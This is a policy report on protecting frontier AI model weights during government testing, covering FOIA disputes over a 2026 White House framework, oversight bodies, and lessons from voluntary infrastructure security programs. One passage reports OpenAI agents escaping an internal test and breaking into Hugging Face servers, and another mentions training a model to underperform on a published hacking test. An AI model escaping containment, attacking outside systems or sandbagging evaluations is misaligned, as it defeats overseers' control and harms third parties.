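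Penalties for staff don't keep hackers out of drug regulators. In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The companies still had their patents and factories, and a rival could not have made the vaccine from those documents alone. A thief with stolen weights would need only suitable computers to run the model, so AI developers need stronger protection than drug companies do. They can also demand it, because they may lawfully refuse a test, whereas a drug company must hand over its data to sell a drug.

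### What an agreement could require

Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles, such as giving testers the least access they need and ending that access on a set date. The table applies these principles to the US framework.

| Question | What is publicly known | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the weights? | Reports mention high-security storage but not who runs it | Only the developer, unless a necessary test can't run any other way |
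| Who keeps logs? | Reports mention detailed logs but not who reads them | Both sides record each user, time and volume of data |
| When does access end? | The review lasts up to 30 days, but no deletion rule is public | Accounts close and copies disappear on a fixed date |
| Who reports a breach? | Nothing | Each side tells the other within 72 hours |
| Who bears the loss? | The order gives developers no right to sue | A contract sets compensation |

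Logging testers' questions could cause disputes, because the government won't want a developer to read the classified ones. A log of only who connected, when, and how much data left the system would avoid this problem and could still reveal a theft. Limiting how fast data can leave, as RAND recommends for SL4, would give both sides time to act on a warning.

Promptly deleting the government's copy of a model would avoid most of the theft risk it adds. In the example above, a copy deleted after 30 days would raise the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to just over 10.1 percent, while a copy kept all year would raise it to 11.8 percent. But testers don't always lose access on time. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* notes that without standard procedures for withdrawing access, they may keep it indefinitely. Deletion is also hard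 to prove, since a copy may survive in a backup. Encrypting the weights with a key that only the developer can renew would help, because any forgotten copy would become useless when the key expired.

The 72-hour notice would use the same deadline that defense contractors already have for reporting cyberattacks. Officials might resist giving notice during a secret investigation, but a developer that doesn't know about a theft can't warn its customers or check whether the intruder also reached its own network.

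Compensation would be the hardest term to negotiate. US budget law generally stops agencies from promising open-ended payments that Congress has not funded, so any promise would need a cap. A cap of $100 million would be about half the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, and the money would not undo any harm to national security. A developer that expects to bear most of the loss has a good reason to keep the weights on its own servers and let testers only query the model, even if that makes the tests less thorough.

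## Who can check a confidential security agreement?

A promise to delete a copy of a model, or to guard the weights better, is worth little if nobody can find out whether the company or agency kept it. Checking is hard when the agreement is confidential. Such an agreement may keep secret a company's weaknesses, the standard it has to meet, and whether it met that standard.

### What needs to stay secret

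Secrecy is easiest to justify for a company's security weaknesses. Suppose a government red team finds that an old maintenance account can reach the servers holding a developer's weights. Publishing that before the company closes the account would show foreign intelligence services where to attack and give other developers a reason to refuse tests. Once the company has fixed the problem, there is less reason to keep it secret.

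The standard itself usually needs much less protection. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to design systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A rule limiting how fast data may leave the systems that store model weights is useful even if attackers know about it. NIST publishes the requirements for defense contractors, and RAND published its security levels. Some details should still stay secret. A spy could use a list of the intrusion methods a company must detect to figure out which methods might go unnoticed, and a developer could train its model to do badly on a published test of hacking ability.

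The hardest decision is whether to publish which companies met the standard. A spy who learns which of six developers failed knows which one to attack. Publishing only a total, such as "five of six passed", hides the name, but in such a small industry rivals and former employees may guess it. If none passed, the total exposes them all. But a capable spy can probe a developer's defenses without a published result, while a customer or a member of Congress can't. Press accounts in December 2026 that placed OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3 gave the public important information without describing a particular flaw. Delaying publication would give a company time to fix its defenses first.

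### How the law keeps agreements closed

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The law doesn't cover documents that only a developer holds.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could be expected to damage national security, but not merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. A government report on how foreign spies might defeat a developer's security plan could be classified, but the developer's own private plan isn't classified just because it is sensitive.

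Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency obtains from outside the government. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments. Many lower courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

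A developer's test results could easily qualify for the exemption, since the developer keeps them private and a partnership agreement can supply the assurance of confidentiality. The two sides can therefore do much to bring the results under the exemption. But requesters still have some arguments for release. Unless another law forbids the release, a 2016 amendment generally requires an agency to foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it. Terms that officials wrote also don't clearly count as information obtained from a company.

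The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002, offers stronger protection. A company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection. If the department accepts the request, federal and state agencies can't release the information under public-records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

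The program may not cover all of an AI developer's systems, because it is unclear which ones count as critical infrastructure. It also does not protect information that an agency compels a company to provide, so a mandate would need its own secrecy rules. Protected information is kept from the public, but Congress and GAO, which oversee the program, may see it, and investigators may use it in criminal cases.

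Officials can also close meetings to the public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires officials who seek collective advice from a group of outsiders to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and balance the group's membership. But officials can close sessions that involve classified information or commercial secrets, and the homeland security secretary can exempt whole committees from the Act. The department used that power for its main forum with infrastructure companies, which it shut down in 2025. The Act would probably not cover a meeting at which officials only explain a finished policy.

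Even a requester with a good legal claim may have to wait too long. The FOIA backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, long enough for an AI developer to release more than one new model.

### The dispute over the August framework

When the White House announced on August 3, 2026, that it had finished the framework, it refused to publish the text. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework, unlike the benchmark, was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that things being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone."

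The same day, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration asking for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that they wanted a reply within 30 days and a public framework set out in statute. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). He routinely receives classified briefings but was asking for basic information about an unclassified document.

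On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the president had ordered in June. According to the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered within the ten days allowed for a decision on faster processing. That office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

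The group sued on September 1. It argued that each new model could pass through the review before the public had seen the rules, and that companies excluded from early access could not learn why. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, and it does not oppose testing. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests.

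*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that 28 organizations wrote to the president on September 9. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, and the lead signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

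The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave Protect Democracy 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus posted screenshots showing page after page of redactions. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found almost nothing beyond the unsurprising fact that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a court filing on September 15. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

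The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The most detailed account is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which draws on the government's letter and its index of the records. The government withheld all 60 pages in full.

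| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | Exemptions 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another law) and 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Exemption 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 (business secrets) |

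The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed their own customers. It cited only the draft order to show the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it listed no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

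### How strong are the government's reasons?

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or the document may contain some classified passages. The 2009 order also lets a senior official classify a document after someone has requested it, but the official must review that particular document first. In the letter, officials warned of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't quite match any of the order's three levels (damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage).

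The government invoked Exemption 3 by relying on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps shared warnings and defensive measures secret. Parts of the framework might describe such measures, but a procedure for reviewing models is not obviously a defensive measure.

Exemption 5 protects advice that officials receive before making a decision, so it fits a draft order better than a finished policy. It also protects communications with the president and his close advisers, and that protection can extend to final documents. But the government can waive this second protection by sharing a document widely. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York applied that rule to a secret legal memo on military strikes against boats. The judge, Engelmayer (2026), refused in *Opinion & Order* to withdraw an order that the government show him privately how widely it had shared the memo.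 His ruling doesn't bind the Washington court hearing the AI case, but the government let at least three companies review a draft of the framework, which makes a waiver easier to argue.

The government's best argument is for withholding the names of the trusted partners. A developer normally keeps its customer list private, and naming the partners would show hackers who has early access to a powerful model. That doesn't justify withholding the criteria for choosing them. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said there was no such part in any of the 60 pages, which is surprising because they include a seven-page procedure for a voluntary program.

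As of early December, no court was publicly known to have ruled on these exemptions. A judge could inspect the records privately and order some of them released. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would learn little about how well developers guard their weights, because the framework mainly concerns the testing and early release of models. Other sources may also be providing less information, since CAISI has reportedly halted its public reports.

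### What each overseer could see and do

The public does not have to see everything if somebody independent can. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Check | What it can reveal, and to whom | What can follow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Classified and commercial secrets, to its members and cleared staff | Subpoenas, hearings, new laws or funding conditions | The majority party controls most subpoenas |
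| GAO | Most agency records, to its auditors | Public findings and recommendations | It can't order a repair and has limited access to companies |
| Inspector general | One agency's records, to investigators | Document subpoenas, and reports to the agency and Congress | Each covers a single agency |
| Cleared outside auditor | A developer's systems, as far as its contract allows | Tests and a certificate | The developer may choose and pay the auditor |
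| Public standard with a secret annex | The main requirements to everyone, and sensitive details to assessors | Public debate about whether the standard is strict enough | It doesn't show who complies |
| Required disclosure | A developer's stated practices, to everyone | Fines for breaking the disclosure law | The developer writes its own promises |

Congress has the most power to check a confidential agreement, but a few members acting alone have little. The five senators who wrote in August were in the minority party, so they could ask for documents but not compel anyone to produce them, whereas a committee majority could issue a subpoena. Congress could also insist on seeing GOLD EAGLE's terms before renewing the legal protections of the 2015 Act. A senior official said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, according to Protect Democracy.

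Members of Congress may still have trouble using what they learn. A senator who finds out in a classified briefing that a developer failed a test can't simply announce it. The senator can press the agency in private or propose a law, but may be unable to explain publicly why the law is needed.

GAO is better placed to inform the public. When it reviewed security visits to infrastructure sites, it reported, without exposing any site's weaknesses, that few owners had completed improvements. It could similarly report how many developers had accepted advice, how many had acted on it and how long repairs took. However, it would need a law or a contract term to examine a developer's own records. Intelligence agencies have also long resisted some of its requests, which is a problem when the NSA decides which models the framework covers.

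An inspector general can look further inside an agency. The Commerce Department's inspector general could check whether CAISI deleted its copies of a model, and the NSA's could check whether the agency used a model for anything besides testing. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handled the trusted-partner lists, is part of the Executive Office of the President and has no inspector general of its own. Inspectors general also need to be able to criticize an administration without losing their jobs, and the president dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

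### Outside auditors

Neither GAO nor an inspector general is set up to spend months trying to steal a developer's weights. Cleared specialists could do that and report to both the company and the government. The audits promised in the White House Accord would be less independent, because each developer hires its own auditor. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, another coalition, made up of ARI and its partners, called for mandatory, independent audits, since voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

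Voluntary review can still reveal a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, and the investigators published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. According to Protect Democracy, they found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Within about six weeks, the public learned why the safeguards had failed. But OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and another developer could decline to after a theft that nobody outside had noticed.

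The government's own assessments need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while agencies still make the decisions, much as outside assessors already examine cloud services before agencies approve them. But the centers depend on government sponsors, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

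Auditors also need a standard that others can judge, and nuclear security offers a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their likely training, weapons and inside help, but keeps more specific details secret. It must also report the results of its mock attacks to Congress in both classified and unclassified versions.

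An AI partnership could work similarly. It could publish a requirement that a developer be able to stop a standard operation by a leading state, while keeping the attack techniques secret. Testers would give their findings to the developer and a congressional committee immediately. After a set period, perhaps 180 days, the government would publish whether the developer had passed and whether it had fixed any serious problems. A developer might refuse to join on those terms, but its refusal would be informative if the government published the names of the members.

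### Making companies publish their own practices

Some states instead leave many security choices to developers but require them to describe those choices. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

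The developer must then follow its framework. Breaking it, or making a materially false statement about following it, can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is small for a company of this size, but it lets the state attorney general enforce a promise the company wrote itself. The law doesn't require a particular security level, so an honest developer with weak defenses could comply.

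SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing and ask the state to look into it, which they can't easily do with an unpublished agreement.

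The law does not require an outside audit. It relies partly on employees by protecting certain staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Their reports could be valuable because a security engineer knows whether the company follows its published rules, while someone who reads those rules can only compare them with other developers' rules.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure requirements. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most reports under SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Congress could override both laws. In the September 16 letter, ARI and its partners asked the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

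SB 53 has a large gap on espionage. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly might cause neither, at least for a long time. The developer could then know about the theft and not have to report it under that part of the law.

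## Have voluntary infrastructure partnerships improved security?

The agreements between governments and AI developers are too new and too secret to show whether they have made theft harder. Infrastructure has a longer record, since many banks, power companies and shippers have taken part in voluntary security programs for 20 years or more. Companies often value these programs, but there is little good evidence that joining makes attacks on members fewer or less harmful.

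### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence would be that members suffer fewer or less damaging breaches than similar companies outside the program. Program managers more often report how many companies joined, how many meetings they attended and whether they were satisfied. These figures are easier to collect, but companies may attend meetings without improving their security.

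Breach figures can also mislead because careful companies may be more likely to join. Suppose a careful company has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach each year and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. If 80 percent of members but only 20 percent of outsiders are careful, about 3.6 percent of members and 8.4 percent of outsiders will have a breach each year, even if the program does nothing.

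The bias can also make a program look less effective than it is, as it may have with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members polluted more than similar companies. And a program that teaches companies to spot intruders may increase the number of breaches they report.

A good study would follow companies before and after they joined a partnership, alongside similar companies that stayed out. If a program had more applicants than it could serve, officials could choose among them by lottery and later compare the companies admitted with those turned away. Reviewers of the main US programs have had much weaker data.

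### The sector councils

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water and financial services. Companies in a sector can form a coordinating council, which meets with a matching council of officials. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) as a legal framework for these meetings and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an open-meetings law, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

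Industry widely praised CIPAC, according to HSToday's *DHS Finalizing Replacement for Disbanded Critical Infrastructure Security Council, Sources Say*. This is evidence that companies were satisfied with it, but they might also be satisfied with a forum that gave them useful contacts in Washington and did little for their defenses.

The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Infrastructure owners felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and other federal support, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the decision disrupted the trust that had allowed candid discussion. Even if attacks rose after the closure, it would be hard to conclude that the councils had been preventing them, because CISA also lost about a third of its staff around the same time, and the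 law protecting companies that share warnings lapsed that autumn.

In response, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that the group's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. The companies evidently think coordination is worth paying for, though an industry group can't supply classified intelligence itself.

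The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) replaced CIPAC in July 2026, after a gap of almost 16 months. It has councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector threats. Like CIPAC, it is exempt from the open-meetings law. CISA was still setting it up in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

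The main change is that CISA now appoints the members, who used to be chosen by their companies. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that membership should not depend on being in the good graces of an agency or administration. An AI developer would have reason to share that concern. In June 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the government about releasing a model, and under a similar system an official could respond to such a dispute by removing the company from a security forum.

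### Information-sharing centers

Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), usually a private nonprofit that collects warnings from its members and passes them on. A bank that discovers a new kind of fraudulent email can tell its center, which alerts other banks, often without naming the first one. The centers also exchange information with the government.

In 2023 GAO reviewed how federal agencies shared threat information with infrastructure companies. It studied documents and interviewed officials at 14 agencies and seven outside organizations involved in sharing. The agencies used 11 methods. Six obstacles, including late warnings and limits on sharing classified information, were each named by at least a third of the 21 organizations. In one case, the FBI briefed an outside organization about a threat about five months after it was identified.

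Thirteen of the 14 agencies had begun to address the obstacles, but all of them said that problems remained. GAO asked the Office of the National Cyber Director to choose measures of what information sharing achieved, and asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the right mix of methods. The first recommendation remains open and the second is only partly complete. CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, which show that the briefings took place but not whether they worked better than other methods.

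GAO reviewed how information was shared, so its findings can't show whether ISAC members had fewer breaches. The figures for Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's warning service, have the same limitation. In 2025, the DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CISA decide whether to keep the service.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 to help companies and agencies plan for and respond to major cyberattacks together. A cloud company might see hackers using its servers while an intelligence agency knows who they are, and the JCDC is meant to let the two share this information within hours. By May 2024, the JCDC had 321 partner organizations from 12 sectors.

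The fullest public assessment of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). A subcommittee of business executives and former officials heard briefings from government, trade groups and companies. The speakers consistently described the JCDC as valuable and singled out its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when government and companies shared intelligence with each other in near real time. According to the report, the JCDC was also of substantial value during the 2021 Log4j crisis, when a flaw in widely used software exposed systems around the world.

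The committee also found that the JCDC had trouble defining itself. It recommended that the JCDC set clear criteria for participation within 60 days, hold practice exercises at least twice a year, create a directory of which partners could help with what, and focus its daily work on live incidents rather than policy. An organization with 321 partners and unclear entry rules may struggle to keep discussions confidential, which matters when they concern a weakness in one member's defenses.

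The assessment has no figures for attacks stopped or damage avoided, and its accounts come from people already familiar with the JCDC. But they described specific emergencies in which companies acted on what they learned, which is better evidence than the number of members.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

In 2014 NIST published a voluntary framework that helps organizations decide what to protect, how to detect attacks and how to recover. Any company can use it without telling the government, so it is hard to know how many do.

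In 2020 GAO found that only two of the nine agencies responsible for the 16 sectors had developed ways to measure adoption of the framework. All 12 organizations it interviewed were using at least part of the framework and reported benefits, but 12 organizations can't represent the whole economy. Two years later, GAO reported that agencies had measured adoption in three sectors, taken initial steps in four, and taken no steps in the other nine. Officials said that they lacked precise measures and that companies had no duty to answer.

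GAO had asked each of the nine agencies to collect and report improvements across its sectors. The results so far vary widely:

| Sector | What officials examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Recommended activities at 146 utilities that had asked for help | Rose from 38 to 50 percent of the total after two follow-ups |
| Defense industry | Security practices at companies assessed more than once | Average improvement of 42 percent |
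| Hospitals | Survey answers on use of the framework | Respondents had adopted 70.7 percent of it |
| Food and agriculture | Requests for information from companies | Improvement unknown, partly because companies would not share data |
| Energy | Companies' assessments of themselves | Strengths and weaknesses, but no sector-wide measure of improvement |
| Finance | Plans for measures, developed with industry | Treasury says it can't compel companies to answer |

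The water and defense figures are the most useful because officials looked at the same organizations more than once. But the utilities had volunteered for help, and some might have improved without it. They also reported their own practices, and a utility can adopt more practices without becoming much harder to hack.

The Department of Homeland Security came closer to measuring actual weakness by using scans, which are harder to embellish than questionnaires. Among organizations enrolled in CISA's scanning service, the average number of software flaws known to be exploited by hackers fell between April 2022 and June 2023. The decline doesn't show whether similar organizations outside the service also improved over the same period.

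By June 2026, GAO had closed eight of the ten recommendations from its 2020 review, leaving open those to the Energy and Treasury departments. It counted the Agriculture Department's recommendation as implemented even though officials had concluded that they could not tell how much the framework had helped. GAO can therefore close a recommendation because an agency tried to measure the framework's benefit, even if the agency could not do so.

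### Fewer inspections for safer cargo

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) offers companies a more concrete reward, as members' cargo generally faces fewer inspections and moves through some ports faster. Since November 2001, importers, carriers and other businesses have been able to join by meeting US Customs and Border Protection's security requirements on matters such as container seals, staff checks and computer security. Customs specialists review a company's application and later check its practices.

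The program had almost 11,000 participants in August 2025, and participants accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) examined customs records of seizures and other incidents from fiscal years 2020 through 2024. About 480 participants were involved in roughly 2,200 of the 215,000 incidents, or around 1 percent. Nearly half of the participants' incidents involved drugs.

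Members of the program bring in half of all imports but appear in 1 percent of incidents, which is only weak evidence that the program improves security. Express delivery services accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, and a stream of small parcels is very different from a manufacturer's containers. The count also left out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices found. The biggest problem is that customs officers inspect members' cargo less often as a reward for joining, so they are likely to miss more of what members carry.

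Enforcement was patchy. Program rules called for a formal analysis after every incident involving a member, but staff completed only 35 in five years. Records listed 166 suspensions and removals, but GAO found apparent duplicates and judged the enforcement data unreliable. After staff declined to analyze a seizure involving one air carrier in September 2021, the carrier had 37 more incidents before the program suspended it. The program reinstated the carrier in April 2024, and it had another 76 incidents by the end of September, including one on the day it returned. The carrier may not have been to blame for all of these, since a big carrier handles cargo for many shippers, but staff had not recorded why they declined to analyze the 2021 seizure.

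These problems were not new. In the title of its 2005 audit, GAO wrote that the program gave "Limited Assurance of Improved Security". GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) found that a data system had wrongly altered members' certification dates. Customs did not update its original security requirements until 2020, although a 2006 law required it to review them every year.

According to GAO, the agency had carried out all six of GAO's latest recommendations by May 2026. The agency now has criteria for punishing members, quarterly checks of its data and a five-year plan with performance measures. These changes make a better evaluation possible, but they are too recent for anyone to tell whether smuggling has become harder.

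### A British scheme with insurance data

The evidence on Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, comes closer to measuring security outcomes. Organizations earn a certificate by putting five basic controls in place, including firewalls and prompt software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an outside body reviews the organization's self-assessment, and a higher level adds technical testing. The scheme is voluntary for most companies, although some government contracts require it.

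A 2024 government evaluation reported that organizations with these controls made 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. A claim usually follows a costly incident, so this is much better evidence than a satisfaction survey. Careful organizations may be more likely to seek a certificate, which could explain some of the gap. But even if it explained half, the remaining difference would be substantial.

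The result is weak evidence about espionage. Cyber Essentials is designed to stop common attacks, roughly the kind that RAND's lowest security levels address. A foreign intelligence service could get past the scheme's five controls, and a company that never noticed a theft would not file an insurance claim.

### Do governments and companies want the same thing?

Some scholars think better management can't fully solve these problems. Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter argued in *Public–Private Partnerships Are No Silver Bullet* (2009) that companies and governments often have different interests in protecting infrastructure. A company wants to stay in business at a reasonable cost, while a government also cares about rare disasters that would mainly harm people outside the company. They still supported cooperation, and wanted governments to coordinate and encourage networks of companies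 that largely govern themselves, since officials could not closely supervise so many firms.

Madeline Carr argued in *Public–Private Partnerships in National Cyber-Security Strategies* (2016) that politicians in Britain and the United States were reluctant to take charge of security in privately owned systems, while companies were reluctant to accept responsibility or liability for national security. A partnership could then hide that nobody had agreed to do the expensive work. This applies to AI security too, since the developer and the government could both support SL5 while each expected the other to pay for it.

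Defenders reply that partnerships mainly provide trust and speed, which audits tend to miss. During an attack, a security engineer who already knows the right official can get an answer in minutes. If that answer helps stop the attack, no database records it. The JCDC's work on Ukraine and the companies' reaction when CIPAC closed both support this argument.

But officials could measure speed by recording when an agency learned of a threat, when it warned the companies and when each company fixed the problem. Such a record can show failure as well as success, as the FBI's five-month delay shows. Trust is harder to measure, and one decision in March 2025 showed that it is easy to lose.

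### What carries over to AI developers

The programs with the best records (the water and defense assessments, C-TPAT and Cyber Essentials) have a written standard, known participants and someone who collects results. C-TPAT and Cyber Essentials also offer a benefit that the organizers can take away. Mitch and colleagues similarly concluded that security regimes depend on capable leadership, clear requirements, checks and enforcement, and work less well if any of these is weak. C-TPAT had rules covering all four, but for years it didn't follow some of them.

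A partnership with AI developers could do this more thoroughly because there are few of them. C-TPAT had 157 employees in July 2025, or about one for every 70 participants. A government team of a dozen people could assign two to each of six developers. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA has identified about 100 vital companies for an initial round of talks on hardening, based on their national importance and intelligence about what hackers seemed to value. The same criteria would probably put a leading AI developer near the top of any list.

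Those talks would need different content for AI developers. Many cover how a company could isolate its systems during an attack and recover afterward. That suits a water plant, which can restore service, but it would not help a developer whose weights have already been stolen. CISA's experience may also go unused, because the White House's AI task force left the agency out, as Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

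The small number of developers also makes results harder to measure. Suppose each of six developers has a 10 percent chance of a detected theft each year, and a partnership cuts this to 5 percent. The chance of a year with no detected thefts rises from 53 percent to 74 percent. Such a year is likely either way, so it would be weak evidence that the partnership worked. If all six joined, there would be no similar developers outside the partnership to compare them with. The most skillful thefts might also never be detected.

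Repeated test attacks would provide better evidence. A red team could try to copy each developer's weights when the partnership began and again every year, recording how far it got and how long the defenders took to notice. Some of the testers should change each time, or a developer might learn to stop one team's favorite methods without becoming much safer against other attackers. The tests would also need to keep up with attackers, whose AI tools are improving.

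Developers would also want something in return, as C-TPAT's members do. The government could, for example, offer a shorter pre-release review to developers whose defenses held up in testing. C-TPAT shows why the reward should not include fewer security tests, since officials would then be least likely to notice problems at the companies they trusted most.

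## Why did chemical and electricity security become mandatory?

Chemical plants, electric utilities and pipelines in the United States all began with voluntary security rules, and the government later imposed mandatory ones. The voluntary rules failed in different ways. Most chemical facilities were outside the main industry program, some utilities belonged to their industry's program but didn't follow its rules, and a major pipeline company put off a security review the government had offered. The chemical mandate has since expired, returning that industry to voluntary rules.

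### The chemical industry's security code

After September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists could attack a chemical plant and release toxic gas over a city. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003), a worst-case accident at any of 123 US facilities could put more than a million people at risk. No federal law explicitly required these facilities to guard against an attack. The Environmental Protection Agency thought it might be able to require better security under the Clean Air Act, but did not try because it expected lawsuits. The industry had so far successfully opposed new legislation, and the administration let it pursue voluntary measures, according to Government Executive's *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (2003).

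The main measure was a security code that the American Chemistry Council (ACC) adopted in June 2002 and made compulsory for its members. The ACC is the trade association behind Responsible Care, whose members had not cut pollution faster than other companies in King and Lenox's study. The code required each company to assess its sites' weaknesses by an approved method, plan and make improvements, and have an outsider confirm the work. By October 2005, 95 percent of members had affirmed that they had a security management system in place, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006). The ACC estimated that its members had spent $2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks.

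The outside check was limited. An insurer, a police officer or a local emergency responder could do it, and only had to confirm that the company had made the improvements in its plan, such as adding a fence. Nobody at this stage judged whether the original assessment was sound or whether the planned improvements were enough, although members also had to undergo periodic audits of their security programs.

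Another association, which represents chemical distributors, expelled 20 companies that failed to meet the requirements of its safety and security program or pass its outside check. The expulsions show that an industry group can enforce its own rules, but an expelled company could keep handling the same chemicals with less oversight.

Most facilities were never part of the ACC's program. In 2003 its members owned about 1,000 (7 percent) of the roughly 15,000 facilities that held large amounts of the most hazardous chemicals. Two years later GAO reported that about 1,100 facilities were taking part in the voluntary effort. Many of the others were water plants, refrigerated warehouses or farm suppliers, which had little reason to join an association of chemical manufacturers. Some belonged to other associations whose own security programs ranged from strict requirements to general advice.

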